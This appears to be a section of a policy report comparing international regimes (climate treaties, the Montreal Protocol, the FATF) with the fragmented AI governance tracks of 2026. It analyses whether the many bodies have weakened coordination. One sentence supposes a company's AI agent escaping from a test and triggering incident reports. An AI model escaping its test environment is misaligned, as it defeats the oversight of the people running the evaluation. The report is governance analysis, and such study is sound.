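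Smaller forums sometimes made progress in the meantime. In 2009 the G20 agreed to reduce fossil fuel subsidies, and a World Bank fund for reducing deforestation advanced while UN talks on deforestation stalled. Some studies also find that the Montreal Protocol did more to reduce warming gases than Kyoto, although its purpose was to protect the ozone layer. But the Bush administration's clean technology partnership of six Pacific and Asian countries, including China and India, achieved little, partly because others doubted that the United States would deliver the promised benefits.

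Whether a regime complex works depends on how its parts fit together. Keohane and Victor propose six tests:

- coherence: the parts support one another
- accountability: others can hold members to a standard and penalise them
- effectiveness: the rules are suitable and members mostly follow them
- determinacy: the rules are clear enough to plan by
- sustainability: the arrangement would survive all but a large shock
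- epistemic quality: the rules fit the science, and members can revise them

The climate institutions of 1997 to 2008 did badly on all six criteria. Keohane and Victor were therefore defending a form of organisation whose best-known example they thought was failing. In the published version (2011), they added that there was little reason to expect emissions to fall fast enough to limit warming to two degrees. Their argument is a persuasive warning against waiting for a perfect treaty, but it gives no reason to expect several weak agreements to add up to a strong one.

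### Who gains from having many forums?

Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* that powerful states gain most from fragmented rules. Their argument begins with vote trading. In a parliament, a member who cares about farming can support a colleague's transport bill in return for a vote on farm subsidies. Small states could do the same if one forum dealt with many subjects. For example, Fiji might support Kenya on trade in return for Kenya's support on shipping. If each subject has its own treaty and meetings, small states have little to exchange, and their interests are too varied for them to agree easily on any one subject.

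Powerful states can also leave a forum that stops suiting them, or threaten to. A small state that walks out usually takes little with it. Finally, a patchwork of institutions looks like an accident, so no government has to take responsibility for its faults. Benvenisti and Downs identify four ways in which powerful states keep things like this:

1. They make many narrow agreements instead of a few broad ones.
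2. They negotiate at one-off or infrequent meetings.
3. They avoid creating courts or secretariats with much independent authority.
4. They move to another forum, or create one, when weaker states gain influence in the old one.

(The AI summits fit the second description rather well.)

The paper accepts that much of the post-war system grew as governments dealt with one problem after another, but it also sees the result as partly deliberate. The UN Charter required specialised agencies such as the International Monetary Fund to coordinate through the UN's Economic and Social Council, and the great powers did nothing to support that coordination. Climate policy offers some support for this view. Biermann and colleagues found that several American-backed climate partnerships included leading developing countries but excluded the poorest ones, and that most developing countries wanted to keep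 negotiations at the UN, where their numbers gave them influence.

Evidence that powerful states benefit from fragmentation does not prove that they planned it, and a unified institution does not always serve a weaker state, as Kazakhstan discovered. International lawyers also disagree about how harmful fragmentation is. Peters (2017) wrote that it was "time to bury the f-word", meaning fragmentation, because courts and other bodies had learned to coordinate the different branches of international law. That coordination is a good reason to worry less about contradictory rulings, but it does little to help a government that has no influence over the rules.

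### Do stricter treaties attract fewer countries?

The largest test of the trade-off between depth and membership found only limited support for it. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, studied 211 global environmental treaties and protocols that any country could join. They recorded whether each text had certain features and counted how many countries had ratified it by 2006, allowing for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open. The table gives the estimated effect of each feature with the others held constant.

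| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Money or technical help for any member | +79% | Yes |
| Money or technical help for developing countries only | +648% | Yes |
| A procedure for settling disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes, but not when the sample omits protocols |

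Specific targets discourage countries from ratifying, as the theory predicts, but aid appears to far outweigh this effect. A rise of 648 per cent means about seven and a half times as many ratifications. Since the effects multiply, a treaty with both targets and aid for developing countries would attract about 5.2 times as many ratifications as one with neither (0.70 × 7.48). Aid had an even larger effect among the poorest countries, which fits the idea that some governments stay out because they cannot afford to comply.

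The figure for aid probably overstates its effect. Negotiators are most likely to offer money when a treaty needs developing countries, and such treaties would attract more of them even without aid. The authors acknowledge this and could not fully correct for it. They also think they may have underestimated how much strict targets deter countries, because negotiators may have weakened the targets before anyone signed. The count also leaves out subjects on which talks failed completely, because they produced no treaty.

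The results on monitoring and enforcement also need careful interpretation, because the study recorded only whether a treaty had such provisions. Many were probably nominal, and governments have little reason to object to inspections that never happen. The findings therefore don't show that states would accept inspectors in their data centres as readily as they accept reporting requirements.

Counting ratifications also hides differences between members. The study classed Kyoto as a treaty with specific targets and recorded 109 ratifications, many more than the 64 its model predicted. But most of those countries had no target to meet, which partly explains why so many joined. Exempting countries from targets is one way around the trade-off, but a poor one if their emissions are growing.

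A long list of members doesn't show that a treaty works either. Bernauer and colleagues' 2013 study quotes an earlier one by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom on a plan to clean up the Mediterranean. The plan's members reached consensus by removing any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution then increased. Both studies can be right, because the earlier one looked at what members did and the 2013 study looked at how many there were.

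### Four small groups and the countries outside them

These four cases better document why particular outsiders joined or refused than large samples, which can only show which features go together. In each case, a small or mostly rich group of countries wrote the first rules.

| Agreement | Main outsiders | What the group offered them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Agreement on Investment, 1995–1998 | Most developing countries | A chance to join the finished text | France withdrew and the talks ended |
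| Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, 2008–2012 | Brazil, China, India and most other countries | A chance to join the finished text | The European Parliament rejected it, and it never took effect |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | China, India and most other developing countries | More time to comply, a fund from 1990, and trade restrictions on those that stayed out | Every UN member had joined by 2009 |
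| Financial Action Task Force, 1989 | Nearly every country outside the G7 and a few partners | Removal from a public blacklist, and help with new laws | More than 200 countries and territories committed to its rules |

#### Two agreements that failed

Adan suspected that exclusion sank the first two agreements, but the order of events points to opposition at home.

The investment agreement would have protected foreign investors and let them bring claims against governments. OECD members negotiated it among themselves while some other countries observed. Campaigners obtained a draft in 1997 and published it online, and broad opposition grew in Canada, France and other member countries. The members also disagreed over exemptions for culture and over American sanctions. France left in October 1998, and the talks ended that year without an agreement for non-members to accept or refuse.

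Later events are harder to reconcile with Adan's explanation. Some governments took the subject to the WTO, which had far more developing countries among its members. Those countries opposed talks on investment rules, and the WTO dropped the subject from its negotiations in 2004. Including developing countries in the earlier talks might have produced a better text, but it could also have ended those talks sooner.

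The anti-counterfeiting agreement, which covered fake goods and copyright, including on the internet, got further. New Zealand was one of the negotiating countries, hosted a round of talks in Wellington in 2010 and signed the following year. China and India criticised the agreement at the WTO in 2010, but the negotiators finished it anyway. In early 2012, tens of thousands of people protested against it in Poland and other European countries, mainly over privacy, freedom online and the secrecy of the talks. The European Parliament rejected it that July by 478 votes to 39. The agreement needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ever ratified it.

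Exclusion may still have contributed indirectly. Governments that negotiate in a closed group often keep the talks secret from their own citizens too, and secrecy gave opponents one of their best arguments in both failed negotiations. Publishing drafts early might have answered that argument without adding any countries. Exclusion alone doesn't distinguish the failures from the successes, because the Financial Action Task Force started with an even smaller group.

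#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries could join from the start, but rich countries had done most of the bargaining. By 1989 only ten developing countries had ratified it. According to Biermann and colleagues, CFC use seemed to have risen most sharply in 13 developing countries, of which only Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela had joined. A UN working group warned that the protocol could not be fully effective until every country was a party.

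The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members by 1990, but China and India stayed out. In June 1990, members meeting in London agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries replace the chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Bernauer and colleagues attribute much of the protocol's wide membership to this assistance, but their study did not record trade restrictions, so they could not compare the effects of the two. Barrett put more weight on the threat of trade restrictions. The import ban was due at about the same time as the offer of money, so the timing does not show which mattered more. It does suggest that the threat alone was not enough to persuade China and India to join, at least before the ban took effect.

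Biermann and colleagues treat the protocol as a warning against starting small, since China and India, the two largest outsiders, joined only after members had changed its basic structure. But the two countries obtained money without weakening the rules for everyone else. At the same London meeting, rich countries replaced their target of halving CFCs with a promise to end their use by 2000. The agreement became stricter and broader at the same time, contrary to the simple version of the trade-off between depth and breadth. Members could afford to pay because the fund was small compared with the damage they expected from a thinner ozone layer.

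#### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It began with 16 members and in 1990 issued forty recommendations, which are not a treaty. Non-member countries had no part in writing them and at first could ignore them.

That became much harder in 2000, when the FATF published a list of 15 countries and territories that it considered uncooperative. The list included four Pacific islands, the Cook Islands, the Marshall Islands, Nauru and Niue, the last of which had fewer than 2,000 people. The FATF imposed no fines, but it warned banks to be careful with customers from the listed places, and a small economy that loses its links with foreign banks has trouble paying for imports. Nauru, which had licensed about 400 banks with no real offices, faced tougher measures from late 2001. It abolished those banks and came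 off the list in 2005. The FATF listed 23 countries and territories in all and had removed them all by October 2006.

This is strong evidence that a small group can make outsiders change their laws. It is much harder to tell whether money laundering has fallen as a result. The pressure is also uneven. In 2016 the FATF's own review found that the United States did not comply with its standard on identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF did not blacklist the country. This fits the pattern Benvenisti and Downs describe, since the states that wrote the rules had less to fear from them. Joining can still help a country, though. Russia was on the first blacklist and became a member three years later.

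### What carries over to AI

Trade restrictions suit things that officials can count. CFCs came from a limited number of factories, and customs officers could inspect shipments. AI chips are similar, as are the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, so an agreement to restrict chip sales to non-members could borrow from the Montreal Protocol. A promise to test models carefully is more like the Kyoto Protocol's emission credits, because an outsider sees a certificate but has trouble telling whether what it certifies is real. Without independent checks, adding members to such an agreement could produce more certificates without more careful testing.

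The ozone agreements' timetable would suit AI poorly. They took five years to bring in China and India and 22 to reach every country. AI systems become more capable over such periods, as the ozone-depleting chemicals did not, so an AI treaty with technical limits fixed in its text could be out of date before enough countries had ratified it. Two features of the older agreements would help. Montreal's members can tighten the controls on chemicals already covered without waiting for each country to ratify the change, and the FATF can rewrite its recommendations because they were never a treaty. Keohane and Victor's case for adaptable institutions is probably stronger for AI than it was for the climate.

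Private companies mattered in all these fields, but their incentives differed. A few large manufacturers made most of the world's CFCs. The biggest, DuPont, came to support international limits before the 1987 talks ended, and it could expect to sell the replacements. A developer that gives up a frontier model has no obvious replacement to sell, so it has more reason to resist limits or look for a country without them. Another way to reach such companies is to put duties on the businesses they depend on. The FATF works this way, with banks doing much of its daily work by checking their customers. Chip suppliers and cloud providers could check AI developers in the same way, and the American rule of November 2026 on remote access already pushes them in that direction.

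The climate models' results favoring broad membership are less relevant to frontier training, because few countries have a developer to regulate. A fund like Montreal's would make more sense for tasks that need many countries, such as reporting incidents or preventing the misuse of AI models that anyone can download. It would do little to persuade the United States or China, which don't need the money.

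The FATF's methods have the same limitation. They worked on Nauru, but there is no example in the FATF's history of a small group forcing its strongest member to comply. For frontier AI, the strongest member would be the United States.

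## Is AI governance fragmented, and has that weakened coordination?

AI governance is fragmented, but there is little evidence so far that this has weakened coordination. Most of the agreements create no duties, so there is little in them that could conflict. Governments and companies have been slow to share incident reports and have let some summit promises lapse. The discretion left to companies and the rivalry between the United States and China explain these failures at least as well as the number of separate bodies does.

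### The main tracks

Eight tracks matter most besides the summits and the network of AI safety institutes. The table shows where each stood in November 2026.

| Track | Who belongs | Legal force and task | Latest status | Can any state join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving personally | Advisory; reviews the evidence on AI | Preliminary report in July 2026 | States have no seats, but all can use the reports |
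| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Non-binding discussion | First session in July 2026 | Every UN member has a seat |
| Council of Europe convention | 20 countries and the EU have signed | Treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Not in force in September 2026 | Yes, once it is in force |
| OECD principles | OECD members and some others | Non-binding principles | In use since 2019 | Non-members can ask to adhere |
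| G7 Hiroshima process | G7, with a wider group of supporters | Voluntary code for AI developers | Companies report through the OECD | As a supporter, not as an author |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatories | Treaty that founds an organisation | China ratified in November 2026 | Yes |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Political promises on incidents and military use | Incident channel agreed but not operating | No |
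| White House accord | US government and six companies | Voluntary company controls and audits | Signed in September 2026 | No |

The UN panel reviews the science, and the UN Dialogue gives governments a place to discuss what to do about it. According to the South Centre, the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The panel's first report covers seven subjects, including AI science, the economy and child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the report's central warning that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

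Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, reports that representatives of 170 countries took part in the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva, and that the next will be in New York in 2027. No other track has drawn nearly as many countries. But IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) notes that in the written submissions beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

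The OECD and G7 tracks are older and closely linked. Some countries outside the OECD, such as Brazil and Egypt, have adopted its principles. The Hiroshima process began under Japan's G7 presidency in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The OECD collects the companies' reports on how they are following the code.

#### China's new organisation

The newest body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*). A month later the total was 38 (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries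 to choose*). No G7 or EU country has signed.

Pakistan and Vietnam, which are on none of the five summit lists, both joined WAICO. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Vietnam signed on 31 July, the same day as Brunei, Iran, Sudan and Togo. The State Department had invited Vietnam to observe its Pax Silica summit the month before. A government's absence from the summit texts therefore doesn't show that it lacks interest in international work on AI.

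Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS countries, describes the treaty's terms in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the newspaper Kommersant. Any state may join, and each member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration.

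Sytnik also points out gaps that could give one member more influence than its single vote. The headquarters is in Shanghai and the Chinese government keeps the treaty. The agreement requires regional balance in the secretariat but no rotation of posts. WAICO can accept money from states, companies and individuals, and the agreement does not limit how much one donor may give. The agreement also provides no permanent, independent source of technical expertise, even though WAICO intends to help align AI standards.

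China was the first country to ratify WAICO's founding agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, though that date may apply only to Russia. The Council of Europe's convention has been open for signature since September 2024 and has not yet taken effect. This comparison makes WAICO look somewhat more successful than it is, because a government can more easily ratify a treaty that founds an organisation than one that limits how it uses AI.

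#### The American tracks

The United States and China deal with each other directly. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This is why recent American texts use the abbreviation SI.

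A few days later, on 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". No other government takes part in it, but it may affect other countries more than most declarations do, because several of these companies build frontier models used worldwide.

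Biermann and colleagues' three types of fragmentation allow a rough comparison with other fields. AI governance has features of both the cooperative and conflictive types, and could still move towards either. It has no core institution, although the UN Dialogue could become one, and the main AI powers support different bodies. But its basic rules hardly conflict, because there are so few of them.

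### Has anything gone wrong because of it?

If fragmentation were doing damage, there should be evidence of conflicting duties, duplicated testing, forum shopping, slow sharing of incident reports, or promises that nobody follows up.

#### Conflicting duties

No duties under these eight tracks are known to conflict, in the sense that a government or company cannot meet one without breaking another. A developer can follow the Hiroshima code, the Paris call and the White House accord at once. National laws do differ, however, and the South Centre complains of "competing and sometimes contradictory regulatory approaches".

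The closest thing to a conflict is over membership. The US State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed its AI Opportunity statement, according to a Reuters report in Outlook Business' *China Or US?*. The draft says that belonging to Pax Silica is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not name China, but an American official explained the message as "you can't have it both ways". Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent, and the State Department declined to comment.

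Sytnik notes that WAICO's agreement does not forbid joining both groups, and that the American draft is a political demand with no expulsion procedure to enforce it. Kazakhstan has not broken either group's rules.

Technical standards could produce a more serious conflict. The RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. The institute network and the American standards agency, NIST, are also writing guidance on testing. If China's market required one test and America's another, a developer would have to pass both or build two versions of its model. In Stokel-Walker (2026), *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, says consensus is already "much more difficult to reach". He has seen the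 negotiations first-hand, but he gave no example of a standard that had failed.

#### Duplicated testing

Duplication is wasteful if several institutes run the same test on the same model because they have not shared their results. Nobody appears to have published a count of such cases. The institute network repeats some tests on purpose, which is how it caught the Singaporean team's mistake. Some duplication is therefore worthwhile, at least until evaluators agree on their methods.

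Too little testing seems to be a bigger problem than fragmentation. In September 2026, the White House asked two American companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute, even though both countries belonged to the institute network.

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report may duplicate some work, since both assess the evidence on AI and presumably review many of the same studies. However, the panel's subject is much wider. Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel, so he is well placed to stop the two from contradicting each other by accident, but an arrangement that depends on one person may not outlast his three-year term.

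#### Forum shopping

The clearest proof of forum shopping would be a government that failed to get a proposal through one body and then took it to another. The public record contains no well-documented case of this in AI. However, China founded WAICO and the United States founded Pax Silica, and each can set the agenda more easily in its own body than in the UN.

This resembles a tactic that Benvenisti and Downs attribute to powerful states, which create a new forum once the old ones stop suiting them. But China was taking part in the summits and the UN talks when it proposed WAICO, and it has not left either. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke at WAICO's launch and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023. Xinhua is China's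 state news agency and had an interest in reporting this praise, but Guterres's attendance still suggests that the UN did not regard WAICO as an attempt to replace it.

Smaller countries use the variety of forums to keep their options open. Bangladesh chose to be an observer at WAICO, and Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, was considering an invitation. Campaigners also use alternative venues, which a single central summit would not have given them. Alanoca and Okolo describe how events around the official summits, such as AI Safety Connect, have become more established places for people whose concerns the main programme neglects.

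#### Slow incident reports

Firm evidence shows that reporting has been slow, but fragmentation is not the main cause. In Australia's Medicare case, OpenAI caused most of the three-month delay, and a lack of clear contacts caused only the last few days of it.

The American and Chinese governments have also been slow to set up a joint emergency mechanism for AI incidents. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed one in September. By mid-November it was not operating, and the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The number of members cannot explain the delay, since only two governments are involved.

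#### Promises without follow-up

The best evidence that the summit process itself has weakened coordination is what happened to the plan ministers made in Seoul to define thresholds for severe risk. They hoped to have proposals ready for Paris, but the Paris statement contains none. Nobody formally tracks promises from one summit to the next, so a host who prefers another subject can let a commitment lapse without announcing it. A permanent secretariat would have made that more awkward, though it could not have made governments agree on the thresholds.

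Companies did better. Those that signed the voluntary commitments in Seoul promised to publish safety policies, including risk thresholds, before the Paris summit. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, counted published policies from twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then.

At the New Delhi summit, AI companies promised to study how people use AI in practice and to test their models in more languages. The South Centre reports that they are meant to describe their progress through existing mechanisms such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, which is also voluntary. An Indian initiative can therefore use a system built in another track by the G7 and the OECD, neither of which India belongs to. Because companies choose what to report about themselves, this provides less scrutiny than an audit, but more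 than most summit promises have received.

Funding for poorer countries is further behind. At the New Delhi summit, Guterres called for a $3 billion global AI fund. Five months later Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told reporters that the fund would carry over into the Assembly's next session and that it was too early to discuss figures, according to Donmez. Such funding matters for participation, since aid was by far the strongest predictor of ratification in Bernauer and colleagues' study of environmental treaties.

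### Should there be a single AI body?

Researchers were debating whether fragmented governance weakens coordination even before the first AI summit. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international regimes to compare one central organisation with many smaller ones. The two main arguments they found for centralising were that a central body carries more political weight and that it saves governments from attending many overlapping meetings, which is a particular burden for small states.

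A central institution may also be slow to set up and hard to change afterwards, and it may have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. They thought its effects on forum shopping and coordination could go either way, depending on its design. A good central body would stop governments from picking the most convenient forum, but governments can also make progress on a stalled issue by moving it to another forum, and separate bodies sometimes learn to work together without anyone in charge.

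They concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because governments would be stuck with it. They expected fragmentation to continue and recommended watching whether the separate institutions were organising themselves or proving inadequate. Six years later there is some evidence of both. The New Delhi commitments use the Hiroshima reporting system, but the Seoul thresholds had disappeared by the next summit.

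Roberts and colleagues (2024) argued in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* that competition between states, dysfunctional international bodies and disagreement over priorities made calls for ambitious new institutions unrealistic in the near term. They preferred to strengthen the existing weak regime complex by improving the capacity of its institutions and the links between them.

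Governments have followed only half of this advice. They have not created a central AI authority, but they have mostly added new bodies instead of strengthening the existing ones. The UN, for example, launched the AI for Good Global Commission days after its first Dialogue. Stokel-Walker describes the commission as a group of more than forty heads of state, UN leaders and executives, including some from Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Its tasks of widening access, building trust and narrowing digital divides overlap with those of the Dialogue. An open letter criticised it for including nobody from civil society or universities.

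### Different signatories, similar words

Governments that sign different texts often agree on general principles. In 2019 the G20 adopted AI principles taken almost word for word from the OECD's. China, India and Russia do not belong to the OECD but accepted its language through the G20. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on capacity-building, both without a vote, and each country co-sponsored the other's resolution.

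WAICO's founding agreement continues this pattern, with wording close to that of the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration called for AI that is "safe" and "human-centric". The agreement refers to a "people-centered principle" and to developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026).

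Agreement on broad principles is weak evidence of coordination. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena compared 84 sets of guidelines from governments, companies and other organisations. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half, but the guidelines differed over what these words meant and how to put them into practice. Most governments would also support "safe AI" in the abstract, whatever they think about testing or chip exports.

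The agreements are divided more sharply by membership than by wording. The summits have mostly brought back the same governments, although their number makes them look fragmented. Bletchley had 28 countries at its launch and 29 once New Zealand joined, not counting the EU. Of those 29, 23 also signed in Paris (79 per cent) and 27 endorsed the New Delhi text (93 per cent). By contrast, Pax Silica and WAICO had about 25 and 38 signatories in August 2026, and Kazakhstan was the only country known to be in both.

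These two groups disagree mainly about access to technology, and a common definition of safe AI would not settle that dispute. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* reports that Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept" at the conference that followed WAICO's launch. This was an obvious criticism of American chip controls. Signatories to the newest Pax Silica text commit to working together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology.

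### The autumn of 2026

Governments launched six AI initiatives between 21 September and 15 November 2026, and a seventh four days later. None of them is legally binding.

| Date | Initiative | Governments at launch | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Finnish and Norwegian letter | 20 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports, perhaps a new institution |
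| 25–26 September | US–China incident channel | United States, China | Warnings about AI incidents |
| 29 September | White House accord | United States, with six companies | Company controls and outside audits |
| 9 November | Paris call | 6 countries | A common way to evaluate frontier models |
| 12 November | UK–Norway statement | United Kingdom, Norway | Testing, computing, defence and governance |
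| 15 November | San Francisco Declaration (Pax Silica) | 10 countries | Secure AI supply chains |
| 19 November | Shenzhen understanding | United States, China | Human involvement in military decisions |

The United States took part in four of the seven initiatives, and Norway in the other three. The American ones mostly concern rivals, supply chains and US companies, while Norway's are calls for shared testing and rules. Four countries took part in initiatives from both groups, so the two are not separate camps. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September letter and the San Francisco Declaration. Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration and made its own agreement with Norway.

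That agreement shows how governments can work around a missing signature. Britain did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian letter, and it did not sign the Paris call at its launch. Three days after the Paris meeting, its AI minister and his Norwegian counterpart signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (UK Cabinet Office, 2026). The British institute and a Norwegian body, AI Norway, will share testing practices and knowledge about the risks of advanced models, which is much of what the letter and the Paris call asked for. Norway has no institute in the international network, so it also gains a link to that work. Although the statement is itself another initiative, the ministers promised to promote "more complementary and interoperable" international governance, which suggests that they see the number of initiatives as a problem.

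Other initiatives built on one another too. Signatories of the Paris call cite the September letter as part of the call's groundwork. The San Francisco Declaration's first signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the next week. Germany, the Netherlands and the Commission's president had already signed the September letter. These governments evidently see no contradiction between asking for mandatory tests and joining an American group that prefers light regulation.

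The open competition was between Washington and Beijing. The State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration four days before Trump was due to meet Xi. VOA reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, when asked about the declaration, said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings". The State Department had said the previous year that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any country.

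The autumn's initiatives are most likely to conflict over incident reporting. The September letter led to talks about a pilot programme for sharing reports. The Paris call includes a promise of stronger early warning of serious incidents, and the American and Chinese governments want their own emergency mechanism. The designers of each system will need to decide what counts as an incident, how soon to report it and who may read the report. If their rules differ, a company whose agent escapes from a test could have to file three different reports by three different deadlines. None of these systems appears to be running yet, so their designers could still agree on one definition with very little effort. They could do this without sharing every report, and the American and Chinese governments would surely keep some of theirs private.

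The Shenzhen meeting shows that a bilateral promise may have little detail or documentation behind it. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes. The White House had not yet published its own account, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. For now, the military understanding rests largely on what Bessent told a television interviewer, and it has no known definition of a major action.

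### Fragmentation or rivalry?

Judging whether fragmentation has weakened coordination would require knowing how the same governments would have behaved under a single agreement, and no such comparison exists. In the same years that the number of AI governance bodies grew, models became far more capable, Chinese developers closed much of the gap with American ones, and Trump returned to office. Any of these changes could have affected how governments cooperate.

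Rivalry between the United States and China is the strongest alternative explanation. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, a year before the first AI summit and almost three years before China proposed WAICO, so neither can have caused the rivalry. It is more likely that each government wanted an organisation the other did not run because they already distrusted each other.

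If the number of bodies were the main obstacle, the United States and China should make more progress when they sit in the same one. Both have signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, but neither text led to limits on frontier AI. The UN Dialogue brought 170 countries together and also produced no limits. Baerbock said at the time that agreement among all 193 UN members was "almost impossible", and told reporters that smaller coalitions should go ahead without waiting for it.

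Rivalry does not explain every coordination failure. The American request to withhold models from Britain's institute was a failure between close allies, and Australia is also a US ally. Coordination failed in those two cases because the models belonged to American companies and no rule required anyone to share them. A single global agreement would have helped only if it had required sharing.

Fragmentation may still make the rivalry worse. When the only AI agreements were broad declarations, a government could join them all without offending anyone. With two organisations backed by different sponsors, each sponsor can treat membership as a sign of loyalty, as the draft American letter does. If Washington sends the letter and acts on it, Kazakhstan could lose a place in Pax Silica for joining WAICO, and Singapore would have a strong reason to decline China's invitation. A country would then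 be absent from an agreement that was open to it and whose contents it did not object to.
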